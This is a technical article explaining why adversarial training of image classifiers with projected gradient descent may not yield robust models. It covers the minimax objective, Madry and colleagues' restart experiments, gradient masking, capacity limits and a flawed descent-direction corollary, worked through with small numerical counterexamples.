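# Why adversarial training with projected gradient attacks can fail to produce robust models

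## The minimax problem and the algorithm that approximates it

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning model resist small changes that an attacker makes to its input to cause a mistake. Most research on it concerns image classifiers. During training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each image that most increases the current network's error, and the network then learns from the changed images instead of the clean ones. If the search always found the worst change, and learning from it always made the network safer, the method would come close to guaranteeing robustness. Neither is certain for neural networks, so the trained model may not be robust.

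Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these altered inputs adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that a perturbation too small for a person to notice could change a network's answer, for every image they tried and on every network they studied. Random noise is much less effective. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they added random noise until the digits were hardly readable, and about half the answers were still right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to zero. So adversarial examples are rare points close to the original image, and an attacker has to search for them.

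### The worst case as a training objective

Adversarial training requires a definition of a "small" change to an image. The usual choice is a perturbation set that contains every change δ of at most ε per pixel. This set is called the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, and it forms a box around the image. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, which means that no pixel may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is a crude approximation of "looks the same to a person". Rotating a photograph by a few degrees leaves it recognisable but usually takes it far outside the box. Zhao (2026) still defends the choice in *From Approximation to Emergence* because it states exactly what the attacker can do and lets others reproduce the test.

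Write θ for the network's parameters and L(θ, x, y) for its loss on an image x with true label y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives less probability to the right label. It is a smooth substitute for counting errors, since a bare count gives gradient methods nothing to follow. The robust loss on one image is the loss at the worst allowed perturbation:

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

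where S is the perturbation set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to look for the parameters that make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

with E for the average over the data. This is a minimax problem. Its inner problem, the max, belongs to the attacker, who looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most while θ stays fixed. Its outer problem, the min, belongs to the trainer. The order matters: as the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* points out, the attacker moves second and can tailor the perturbation to whatever parameters the trainer has settled on.

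Planning for the worst outcome is much older than neural networks. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk, and the field of robust optimisation grew up around the idea. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026), a mathematical paper, still presents adversarial training as robust optimisation and uses the term "adversarial budget" for ε.

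The minimax problem is attractive because a network whose maximum loss is close to zero cannot be fooled by any allowed perturbation, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one. But this guarantee requires the true maximum to be close to zero, and the highest loss an algorithm finds is only a lower bound on it.

### One training iteration

Computing the true maximum for every image at every training step is far too slow for networks of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attack climbs, so "descent" is an odd name; it descends on the negative of the loss.) One iteration of training goes like this:

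1. Draw a batch of images with their labels, and hold θ fixed.
2. For each image, pick a random starting perturbation inside the box, so that each pixel's change lies somewhere between −ε and ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the perturbed image. Move each pixel's change by a fixed amount α, up or down according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel.
4. Project back onto the box: cut any change above ε down to ε, and raise any change below −ε to −ε.
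5. Go through steps 3 and 4 K times in all.
6. Hold the perturbations fixed, compute the gradient of the loss on the perturbed batch with respect to θ, and take an ordinary descent step.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε )

and step 6 is

θ ← θ − η · (batch average of ∇θL(θ, x + δ, y))

where η is the learning rate.

Keeping only the sign of the gradient discards information about which pixels matter most, but it gives the steepest ascent under the ℓ∞ norm, as Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. If a step may change each pixel by up to α, and the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the best step moves every pixel by the full α in whichever direction raises the loss. Using the sign also helps because raw gradients at the clean images tend to be too small for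 efficient progress. The attack starts from a random point because otherwise, according to the tutorial chapter, a network can learn a loss surface that is shallow where the attack begins and steep very close by.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8, α = 2 and K = 7 on the 0-to-255 scale; later work often uses 10 steps. The seven steps add seven gradient computations per batch, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. Seven steps can change a pixel's value by at most 14 units, but the allowed range is 16 units wide. If the attack is pushing a pixel toward one end of the range and the pixel starts within 2 units of the other end, it cannot get there. With a uniform random start, this happens to one pixel in eight.

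An older and cheaper attack takes the whole step at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

FGSM is PGD with one step of size ε and no random start. How well it works depends on how well the gradient at the clean image predicts the loss across the rest of the box. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, and its error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But good results against the attack used in training are little evidence of robustness to stronger attacks. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) strongly advise against using FGSM for either attack or defence.

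### A case with an exact answer

For linear classifiers the inner problem has a formula for its solution. A linear binary classifier computes w·x + b and answers +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. With a label y of +1 or −1, the quantity y(w·x + b) is the margin. It is positive when the answer is right, and the usual losses fall as it grows, so the attacker wants it as low as possible. Each pixel adds its own term, y·wᵢ·δᵢ, to the margin, and the pixels do not interact. The attacker therefore does best to set every δᵢ to −y·ε·sign(wᵢ). The total damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which mathematicians write ‖w‖₁:

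worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

A linear classifier with w = (2, −1) and b = 0 gives the input x = (0.5, 0.2), labelled +1, a clean margin of 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. Since ‖w‖₁ = 3, the worst-case margin at ε = 0.1 is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which the attacker reaches by moving the input to (0.4, 0.3). The other three corners of the box have margins of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, and every point inside the box has a margin between 0.5 and 1.1, so the attacker cannot do better. At ε = 0.3 the worst-case margin drops to −0.1, and the classifier misclassifies the perturbed input. The worst-case margin reaches zero at ε = 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

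FGSM finds this answer in one step, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere in the box. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) points out that PGD's extra steps gain nothing here. The formula also explains how tiny changes can do so much harm, because ‖w‖₁ is a sum over all the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier told 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under attack at ε = 0.25, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.

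The outer minimisation is also easy. Substituting the formula into the loss removes the inner maximisation and leaves an ordinary convex minimisation over w and b.

### What a neural network changes

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. Every local minimum of a convex function is also global, so descent with suitable steps cannot get stuck at a worse one. A concave function is a convex function turned upside down, so every local maximum is global and the same reasoning applies to ascent. A non-convex function may have local minima that are not global, but it doesn't have to, and the same is true of local maxima for a non-concave function.

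For linear models the robust loss is convex in the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues still found plain gradient descent slow on it because ‖w‖₁ has kinks, but slow convergence is a much milder problem than getting stuck at a bad local minimum. For the attacker, the usual classification loss is not concave in δ, even with a linear model. But the loss decreases as the margin grows, and the margin is linear in δ, so climbing the loss always leads to the same worst-case value.

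Multiplying the weights of one layer by the weights of the next makes a network's loss nonconvex in its parameters. The smallest example has one weight per layer, f(x) = w₁w₂x. Suppose the target output at x = 1 is 1, the loss is (f(x) − 1)², and an attacker can move x by up to 0.1. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a robust loss of 0.01. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the robust loss is 1, whereas a convex function would be at most 0.01 there. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, so gradient descent that starts there stays there.

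The attacker's problem suffers from the nonlinear units between the layers. The most common unit is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a network with one input and two ReLUs, whose margin under a perturbation δ between −1 and 1 is

m(δ) = 0.5 + 0.5·ReLU(δ + 1) − 3·ReLU(δ − 0.4)

The margin is 1 at the clean input, δ = 0. It falls gently to 0.5 as δ decreases to −1. As δ increases, the margin rises to 1.2 at δ = 0.4 and then drops steeply to −0.3 at δ = 1, where the classifier is wrong. FGSM follows the slope at 0 and jumps to δ = −1, where the classifier is still correct. PGD with small steps from 0 ends up at the same point. That point is a local maximiser of the loss, but the global maximiser is at δ = 1.

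PGD succeeds here if its random start lands to the right of 0.4, which happens 30% of the time, and ten independent restarts would all miss only about 3% of the time. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs instead of one, and the region that leads uphill to the worst perturbation could be a far smaller part of the box. Szegedy and colleagues had already noted in 2013 that their search for the smallest perturbation would be exact for a convex loss but was only approximate for a network. Exact verification, which proves whether any allowed perturbation changes the answer, avoids this problem, but Zhao notes that it is computationally hard for ReLU networks. Mądry and colleagues argued from experiments that PGD still solves the inner problem well enough in practice.

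### Three ways for training to fail

Training with PGD can go wrong in the attack, in the parameter update, or in the solution it finally reaches. Evidence about one may not help us assess the others.

When PGD misses the worst perturbation, the network trains on a less harmful one. Researchers usually test with PGD too, so the same failure can make the network look more robust than it is. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, and any particular attack gives only an upper bound on the true share. In the tutorial chapter's example, a normally trained MNIST network gets 71% of test digits wrong under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 0.1, and an adversarially trained one gets 2.8% wrong. Doubling the number of steps raises the second figure to 2.9%. Training clearly helped, but both attacks on the adversarially trained network follow that network's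 gradients, so both could miss the same harmful perturbations.

The worrying version of this is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to guide the attack to adversarial examples that exist, so the model looks robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists it among the most common reasons why apparently effective defences later break. It can also be unintentional. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes defences designed to mask gradients from training through which a network learns to break gradient descent. Adversarial training inherently carries this risk, because a network can lower its training loss by masking its gradients as well as by becoming robust.

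**The parameter step may not lower the robust loss.** With a small enough learning rate, the step lowers the loss at the perturbations that PGD found. But the robust loss depends on the worst perturbation after the parameters have moved, which may differ from the one PGD found. The usual justification for the step is Danskin's theorem, which under certain conditions equates the gradient of the loss at an exact worst-case perturbation with the gradient of the robust loss. Maini and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply when PGD solves the inner problem only approximately.

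**Training converges to a model that is not robust.** Even if every attack were perfect and every step lowered the robust loss, descent on a non-convex function could level off far from the best parameters. A steadily falling loss does not prove that training is approaching a robust solution, which is a model whose decision boundary stays outside the perturbation sets of the inputs it classifies correctly. A network can also be too small to represent such a boundary, in which case a better attack or optimiser would not help.

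## How Madry and colleagues measured the attack problem

Mądry and colleagues based their case for PGD on measurements. Earlier researchers had concluded that the inner problem was intractable for neural networks, so they replaced the loss with a linear approximation, which leads to one-step attacks such as FGSM. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD repeatedly on the same images to see how much the result depends on where the attack starts.

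### Restarting the attack 100,000 times

If the loss around an image has many local maxima of very different heights, PGD runs from different random starts should finish at very different losses, and a single run would be a poor guide to the worst case. If every run finishes at about the same loss, extra runs add little.

The researchers first ran PGD 20 times per image, each time from a random point in the box, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with and without adversarial training. The loss climbed fairly steadily and levelled off after a small number of steps. The 20 curves stayed close together, especially on CIFAR-10. The researchers then picked five test images from each dataset and ran PGD from 10⁵ random points around each one until the loss stopped rising. For every image, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no outliers. They were much lower on the adversarially trained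 networks.

The runs did not finish at the same place, though. The final perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Along the straight line between two of them, the loss was highest at the ends and lower in the middle, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. So PGD seemed to reach many separate maxima of similar height. Mądry and colleagues compared this to a folk explanation that ordinary training works because the loss has many local minima in the parameters, but most of them are about equally good.

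The levelling-off is weaker evidence than the histograms. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per model from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. The average loss curves looked much alike in adversarially trained models whose robust accuracy differed substantially. A plateau also need not be a maximum, because PGD can get stuck in a cycle, a problem that *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) tries to fix. That paper does support the histograms, though, because in its experiments random restarts made only a marginal difference to measured robustness.

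Based on the histograms, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the gradient of the loss, will find significantly better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack. They likened this to modern cryptography, which provides security only against attackers with a realistic amount of computing power. Almost everyone in machine learning optimises with gradients, so security against first-order attacks would be valuable.

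The conjecture is about what attackers can find. It doesn't say that PGD finds the global maximum, which the guarantee behind the minimax problem requires. Mądry went further in his talk slides, *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*. He inferred from the similar loss values of the maxima PGD finds that they are close to global ones, and therefore give good directions for the parameter update. A later slide adds that much better maxima could exist that first-order methods cannot easily reach.

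### How the trained networks held up

If the conjecture is right, a network trained against PGD should also resist other gradient attacks. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues set ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and trained with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. The network had two convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters. After ordinary training, it classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly but only 6.4% under FGSM. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits and 93.2% under the 40-step PGD attack. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 random restarts, the lowest in their tests.

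That last drop is slightly at odds with the claim that all runs are about equally good. An attack with restarts succeeds on an image if any one of its runs does, so about 250 of the 10,000 test digits survived a single 100-step run but were misclassified in at least one of 20 such runs. The histograms could still be narrow if, for those digits, they include losses on both sides of the value at which the network starts to err. Like the seven-step attack on CIFAR-10, the 40-step attack also cannot move a pixel across its whole allowed range, so a pixel that starts in the third of the range farthest from its target cannot get there.

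For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary residual network, a common design for image classification, and a version with layers ten times wider. They also trained each network on clean images and on FGSM images for comparison. The table gives their results at ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The last column is the average loss on the examples used to train each network.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD | Training loss |
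|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Ordinary, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| Ordinary, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| Wide, clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

The FGSM rows show what a weak attack does to training. The wide network trained on FGSM examples scored 95.1% on FGSM images, compared with 90.3% on clean ones, so the attack was not finding the worst case. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the network overfitting to the very restricted set of perturbations that FGSM produces. Adding a small random step before FGSM hardly changed the score (95.0%), but seven steps of PGD reduced it to zero. At smaller ε, they found FGSM a reasonable attack to train with, because the loss is often close to linear across a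 small enough box.

PGD training did much better. The wide network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, although it had trained against only seven steps. Its accuracy was 46.8% under PGD with a different loss, which directly compares the score of the right class with those of the wrong ones. Perturbations computed on another copy of the network reduced accuracy to 64.2% at worst. These results agree with the conjecture, but all of these attacks follow the gradients of some network, so they are a weak test for maxima that gradients don't lead to.

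Mądry and colleagues did run one such test, on the MNIST network. They switched from the ℓ∞ box to an ℓ2 ball, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. PGD failed to find adversarial examples even at a radius of 4.5, where the changes are large enough to alter which digit a person sees. In an earlier version of their paper, they counted this as significant resistance. In the later version, they added an attack that uses only the network's predictions and no gradients, found the network far more fragile, and wrote that PGD significantly overestimates its ℓ2 robustness.

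The likely cause is the network's learned first layer, which uses only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter just rescales the image, and the ReLU after it sets every pixel below some threshold to zero. This is a sensible defence within the ℓ∞ box because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a black pixel that an attacker raises by 0.3 can still fall below the threshold. But a ReLU that outputs zero also passes back a gradient of zero, so PGD gets no signal about which black pixels to raise further. This is gradient masking, and ordinary PGD training produced it unintentionally. The conjecture technically survives because the attack that exposed the masking isn't first-order, but the network is still vulnerable to it.

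### Why robust networks need more capacity

Mądry and colleagues explained geometrically why a network can be too small to be robust. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes around the data points, not just the points themselves, and this can require a more complicated boundary.

Three points in the plane show that robust classification can require a more complex boundary than standard classification. With positive examples at (0, 0) and (4, 4) and a negative one at (3, 1), the straight line x − y = 1 separates the classes. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1, each example can move anywhere within a square centered on it. The three squares don't overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but no straight line can separate the positive squares from the negative one. The point (1, 1) lies in one positive square and (3, 3) in the other, so any line with both squares on its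 positive side also has the midpoint of those points, (2, 2), on that side. But (2, 2) is a corner of the negative square, so no training method can make a linear classifier robust on these examples.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started from a very small network, with 2 filters in its first convolutional layer and 4 in its second, and kept doubling its size. The small networks could learn to classify clean digits well, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every image. This lowers the robust loss, in a sense, because no perturbation can change a constant prediction. Larger networks reached a lower loss under PGD training.

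On CIFAR-10, widening the network cut the training loss under PGD from 1.11 to 0.0218, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the right class. Measured by PGD, the wide network had nearly solved the minimax problem on its training images. Yet its robust accuracy on test images was only 2.1 points higher than the ordinary network's. The use of a weaker attack in training isn't the main reason, since that seven-step attack also cut test accuracy to 50.0%. Most of the wide network's measured errors therefore come from robustness that did not carry over to new images, which is a different problem from a poor attack or optimiser.

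### What a narrow histogram leaves open

Mądry and colleagues conceded that their exploration "does not preclude the existence of some isolated maxima with much larger function value". They added that such maxima seem hard to find with first-order methods, since they found none even after many restarts.

Take an image with 784 pixels, as in MNIST, and scale the box so that each pixel's change δᵢ runs from −1 to 1. Let the loss be the average of h(δᵢ) over all the pixels. The function h falls in a straight line from 1 at δ = −1 to 0 at δ = −0.2, and then rises in a straight line to 2 at δ = 1. Two ReLUs per pixel are enough to compute it:

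h(δ) = (5/4)·ReLU(−0.2 − δ) + (5/3)·ReLU(δ + 0.2)

The pixels don't interact, so PGD with small steps moves each one uphill to an end of its range. A pixel that starts above −0.2 ends at 1 and contributes a loss of 2. This happens with probability 0.6, because the stretch from −0.2 to 1 makes up 60% of the range. Every other pixel ends at −1 and contributes 1. The final loss is 1 plus the share of pixels that went the right way, so it has

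mean = 1 + 0.6 = 1.6

standard deviation = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 784) ≈ 0.0175

The best of 10⁵ restarts reaches a loss of about 1.68. The true maximum is 2, which a single run reaches with probability 0.6⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. If the classifier makes a mistake only when the loss exceeds 1.8, all 10⁵ runs fail to find the mistake and the image wrongly appears safe.

The example also reproduces most of what Mądry and colleagues saw. The perturbations from two runs typically differ in almost half of the pixels and form an angle of about 88°. The loss along the line between them is highest at the ends, at about 1.6, and falls to about 1.04 in the middle, which is still above the average of 0.8 for random points. The losses cluster because each is an average over hundreds of pixels, and averages of many independent quantities vary little.

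In this example, FGSM goes straight to the true maximum and beats all the random restarts, because the clean image (δ = 0) lies on the side of the valley that slopes up to that maximum. This advantage disappears if the valley moves to δ = 0.2 and the heights at the ends stay the same. An attack from the clean image then stops at a loss of 1, and random restarts cluster around 1.4. Real networks are less extreme because their pixels do interact. The example shows only that narrow histograms are not evidence against a much higher maximum.

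Restarts measure the share of starting points that lead to success. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes this in terms of basins of attraction. The basin of an adversarial example is the region from which the gradient leads to it, and PGD succeeds exactly when it starts in such a basin. If 10⁵ random starts all miss, then with 95% confidence these basins fill less than about 0.003% of the box. But in 784 dimensions, a region with that little volume can still be nearly as wide as the box. A smaller box 98.6% as wide in every direction fills only about 0.0016% of the full one.

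Some networks do have high maxima with small basins. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) drew the same kind of histogram, with 10,000 restarts per image, for networks trained with clean logit pairing. This defence adds a penalty on the network's raw output scores and takes little compute. For some images, only a few starts reached a high loss. Accuracy was 62.4% under PGD with default settings and 4.1% under PGD with larger steps, more of them, and 10,000 restarts. The histogram test can therefore expose a bad loss surface, so it is some evidence in favour of Mądry and colleagues' network that their ten images passed, but ten images are very few. Mosbach and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network on 1,000 test digits. Its accuracy fell from 92.7% with one run to 88.0% with 10,000, so the outcome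 depended on the starting point for nearly 5% of the digits.

Uniform random starts may also be less varied than they look. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) measured the average distance between starting points in the outputs of a robust CIFAR-10 network. It was 0.38 for uniform starts and 6.41 for starts chosen by first taking two gradient steps that pushed the outputs in a random direction. With the same amount of computation, the more varied starts lowered the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 46.06% to 44.45%. This improvement is small and arguably compatible with a conjecture about "significantly" better maxima, but it shows that uniform restarts had missed some successful attacks that can be found using gradients alone.

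*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) provides a better argument for PGD than the histograms do. It reports how much the loss of a CIFAR-10 network differs from a linear approximation inside the box. The gap was around 10 after training with one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 after training with four or more. If the loss is that close to linear, PGD is nearly exact, as it is for linear classifiers. But finding the largest gap in the box is another non-concave maximisation, so a search for it can also miss the worst point.

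Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved that gradient ascent in a small ℓ2 ball quickly gets close to a local maximum of the loss when a two-layer network has random weights and enough hidden units. If the ball is small enough, there is only one local maximum on its surface, and gradient ascent reaches the global maximum with high probability. The number of hidden units has to grow like d^(5/2) for d inputs, which for MNIST is about 17 million times some constant. The theorem also covers only the start of training. In Deng and colleagues' experiments on MNIST with a more practical network, climbing away from the lowest-loss points was much harder for the attack after many epochs of adversarial training.

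More restarts cannot prove that PGD has found the maximum loss, because each one gives only a lower bound on it. A different kind of search can still show that PGD missed adversarial examples. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) describes an attack based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. On MNIST digits where PGD had failed at ε = 0.3, this attack found adversarial examples about 30% of the time.

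Ruling out a higher maximum requires an upper bound on the loss over the whole box. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that convex relaxation gives such a bound by replacing the original problem with a simpler one whose maximum is at least as high. This bound may be too loose to be useful. Exact verification computes the true maximum, and Tjeng and colleagues used it on small networks to find adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

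## Counterexamples in which even a perfect attack does not lead to a robust model

Even if an attack always found the worst perturbation, the parameter update could still go wrong. Two papers from 2023 give examples. In the first, a single update raises the robust loss. In the second, each update changes the parameters so much in response to the attack that training never settles. Both examples use very simple problems, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens in real networks.

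### What Danskin's theorem promises

Because the worst perturbation can change whenever θ does, it isn't obvious how to compute a gradient of the robust loss φ(θ). Danskin's theorem, from 1966, deals with this. Write g(θ, δ) for L(θ, x + δ, y), the loss on one image. The theorem assumes that the perturbation set is closed and bounded, as the box is, and that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with θ and δ. It then gives the slope of the robust loss in any direction h:

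φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of h · ∇θg(θ, δ)

The left side is the directional derivative, the rate at which φ changes as θ starts to move along h. S*(θ) is the set of global maximisers at θ. Perturbations with a lower loss do not appear in the formula because a small enough change in θ cannot make their loss equal the highest.

If there is only one global maximiser δ*, the maximum has a single term, and φ has an ordinary gradient equal to ∇θg(θ, δ*). The trainer can therefore hold δ* fixed when computing the gradient, even though δ* depends on θ. The linear classifier from the first section, with w = (2, −1), x = (0.5, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, illustrates this when the loss is minus the margin. The worst perturbed input is (0.4, 0.3), so with the perturbation fixed, the gradient with respect to w is (−0.4, −0.3). The exact robust loss, −w·x − b + ε‖w‖₁, has the same gradient, since −(0.5, 0.2)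 + 0.1·(1, −1) = (−0.4, −0.3).

If the second weight were 0, changing the second pixel would have no effect, so infinitely many perturbations would be worst-case. ‖w‖₁ has a kink where a weight is 0, so the robust loss has no gradient there.

### The error in the corollary

Mądry and colleagues wanted a result that would also cover ties. A corollary in their appendix takes any global maximiser δ̄ whose gradient ∇θg(θ, δ̄) is not zero. It states that minus this gradient is a descent direction for φ, which means that a small enough step along it lowers the robust loss. The proof takes five steps:

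1. Apply Danskin's theorem to the loss, with the ball of radius ε as the perturbation set.
2. Choose h = ∇θg(θ, δ̄) as the direction. The theorem says that φ′(θ; h) is the largest value of h · ∇θg(θ, δ) among the global maximisers δ.
3. Since δ̄ is one of those maximisers, the largest value is at least h · h = ‖h‖².
4. If h is not zero, ‖h‖² is positive, so φ′(θ; h) is positive too.
5. Therefore −h is a descent direction.

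The first four steps correctly prove that the robust loss φ rises along the gradient. The last step infers that φ must fall in the opposite direction, which does not follow. As Cevher (2023) points out in the lecture slides *Mathematics of Data*, a directional derivative is one-sided. For example, a function at the bottom of a V rises in both directions. The inference would hold if φ had a gradient, because the slope along −h would then be minus the slope along h.

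To find out what happens along −h, we have to put −h into the theorem:

φ′(θ; −h) = − min over δ in S*(θ) of h · ∇θg(θ, δ)

This is negative only if h has a positive inner product with the gradient at every tied maximiser. The gradient at δ̄ meets this condition because it is h itself, but the gradients at the other maximisers may not. The corollary is therefore true when δ̄ is the only maximiser.

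*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample to the corollary. In its simplest form, the loss is g(θ, δ) = θδ, with a single parameter θ and a perturbation δ between −1 and 1. The worst δ is 1 when θ is positive and −1 when θ is negative, so the robust loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero and is therefore a global maximiser. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and according to the corollary the robust loss should fall as θ decreases. Instead, a gradient step with learning rate η moves θ to −η and raises the robust loss from 0 to η, however small η is.

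This refutes the corollary, but the failure is mild. The parameter θ was already at its best value, so no direction could have reduced the worst-case loss. On the next iteration the attack returns δ = −1, and the same step size takes θ back to 0.

### A harmful step when a good one exists

With two parameters, a step can raise the robust loss even though another direction would lower it. Let θ = (θ₁, θ₂), and suppose that just two perturbations matter, with losses

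g₁(θ) = 1 + θ₁

g₂(θ) = 1 − 2θ₁ + θ₂

At θ = (0, 0), the losses at the two perturbations are both 1, and their gradients are a = (1, 0) and b = (−2, 1). If the attack returns the first perturbation, the training step −ηa moves θ to (−η, 0). The loss at the first perturbation falls to 1 − η, but the loss at the second rises to 1 + 2η. The robust loss, which is the larger of the two, therefore rises by 2η for every positive η.

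Training on the second perturbation instead is no better. The step −ηb leads to (2η, −η), where the loss at the first perturbation is 1 + 2η. Training on both with equal weight also fails, because it leads to (0.5η, −0.5η), where the robust loss is 1 + 0.5η.

What works is a weight of about 0.7 on a and 0.3 on b:

c = 0.7a + 0.3b = (0.1, 0.3)

a · c = 0.1 and b · c = −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1

A step along −ηc lowers both losses by 0.1η. Both losses fall only when the weight on a is in the narrow range between 2/3 and 5/7.

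The vector c is the shortest convex combination (weighted average) of a and b, with ‖c‖² = 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1. For any set of tied gradients, the shortest convex combination c has an inner product of at least ‖c‖² with each gradient, so a small step of −ηc lowers every tied loss by at least about η‖c‖². If c is zero, there is no descent direction, as with |θ| at θ = 0, where the tied gradients range from −1 to 1.

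One bad step doesn't mean that training fails, though. Suppose the trainer starts from (0, 0) and keeps taking steps of size η, each time using only the worse of the two perturbations, and using the first when they tie. Measured from the starting value of 1 and in units of η, the robust loss over ten steps goes

0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, −1

Three of the ten steps raise it. But the trainer has used the first perturbation seven times and the second three times, in the same proportions as the best combination. The parameters have reached (−η, −3η), the same point that ten steps of −ηc would have reached.

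The zigzag makes progress here because the losses g₁ and g₂ are linear in θ, so their maximum φ is convex. The gradient at any global maximiser is then a subgradient of φ, meaning the slope of a linear function that touches φ at θ and nowhere lies above it. A small enough step against a subgradient brings θ closer to any given point where φ is lower, even if the step increases φ. Cevher's slides include this convex version of the theorem but note that the adversarial training problem is generally not convex in the parameters. For a neural network, the zigzag could still make progress, but convexity no longer guarantees it.

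### Do near-ties matter?

Two separate maxima will hardly ever have exactly the same loss, so it may seem that training can ignore the problem. Mądry and colleagues made a similar argument about ReLU networks, whose kinks break the assumptions of Danskin's theorem. The kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so the researchers assumed that training would never reach one.

Even a step in a descent direction can raise the robust loss, because parameter steps have a finite size. In the two-parameter example, suppose the loss at the second perturbation instead starts slightly lower, at 1 − m. The first perturbation is then the only global maximiser, so by Danskin's theorem φ has a gradient and −a is a descent direction. After a step of size η, the two losses are 1 − η and 1 − m + 2η, so the robust loss falls only if η is less than m/2. With m = 0.001 and η = 0.01, it rises by 0.019.

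Training also tends to move toward ties for the highest loss. Lowering the highest loss brings it closer to the next highest, and the maximum of several losses is often smallest where some of them are equal, as |θ| = max(θ, −θ) is at θ = 0. The "measure zero" argument is less convincing because an optimiser chooses the parameters instead of drawing them at random.

Networks seem to have many near-ties. When Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack, they found many distinct maxima with similar losses, and Cevher shows the same pattern in the talk *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*.

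Whether these near-ties are harmful depends on the parameter gradients, which neither set of measurements compares. In the example, a step on one perturbation raises the loss on the other because a · b = −2. Two perturbations that push an image toward the same wrong class may well have similar parameter gradients, in which case a step on either one would lower both losses. Each training step also averages over a batch, so lower losses on most images could outweigh a higher loss on one.

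For attacks that find only a local maximum, Mądry and colleagues restrict the perturbation set to a region in which that maximum is global, and apply the corollary there. They conclude that the step lowers the loss at that adversarial example and so makes progress toward a robust model. A small enough step does lower the loss there, which can be shown without the corollary, but this doesn't imply progress toward a robust model. In the two-parameter example, the step lowers the loss at the chosen perturbation by η and raises it at the other by 2η.

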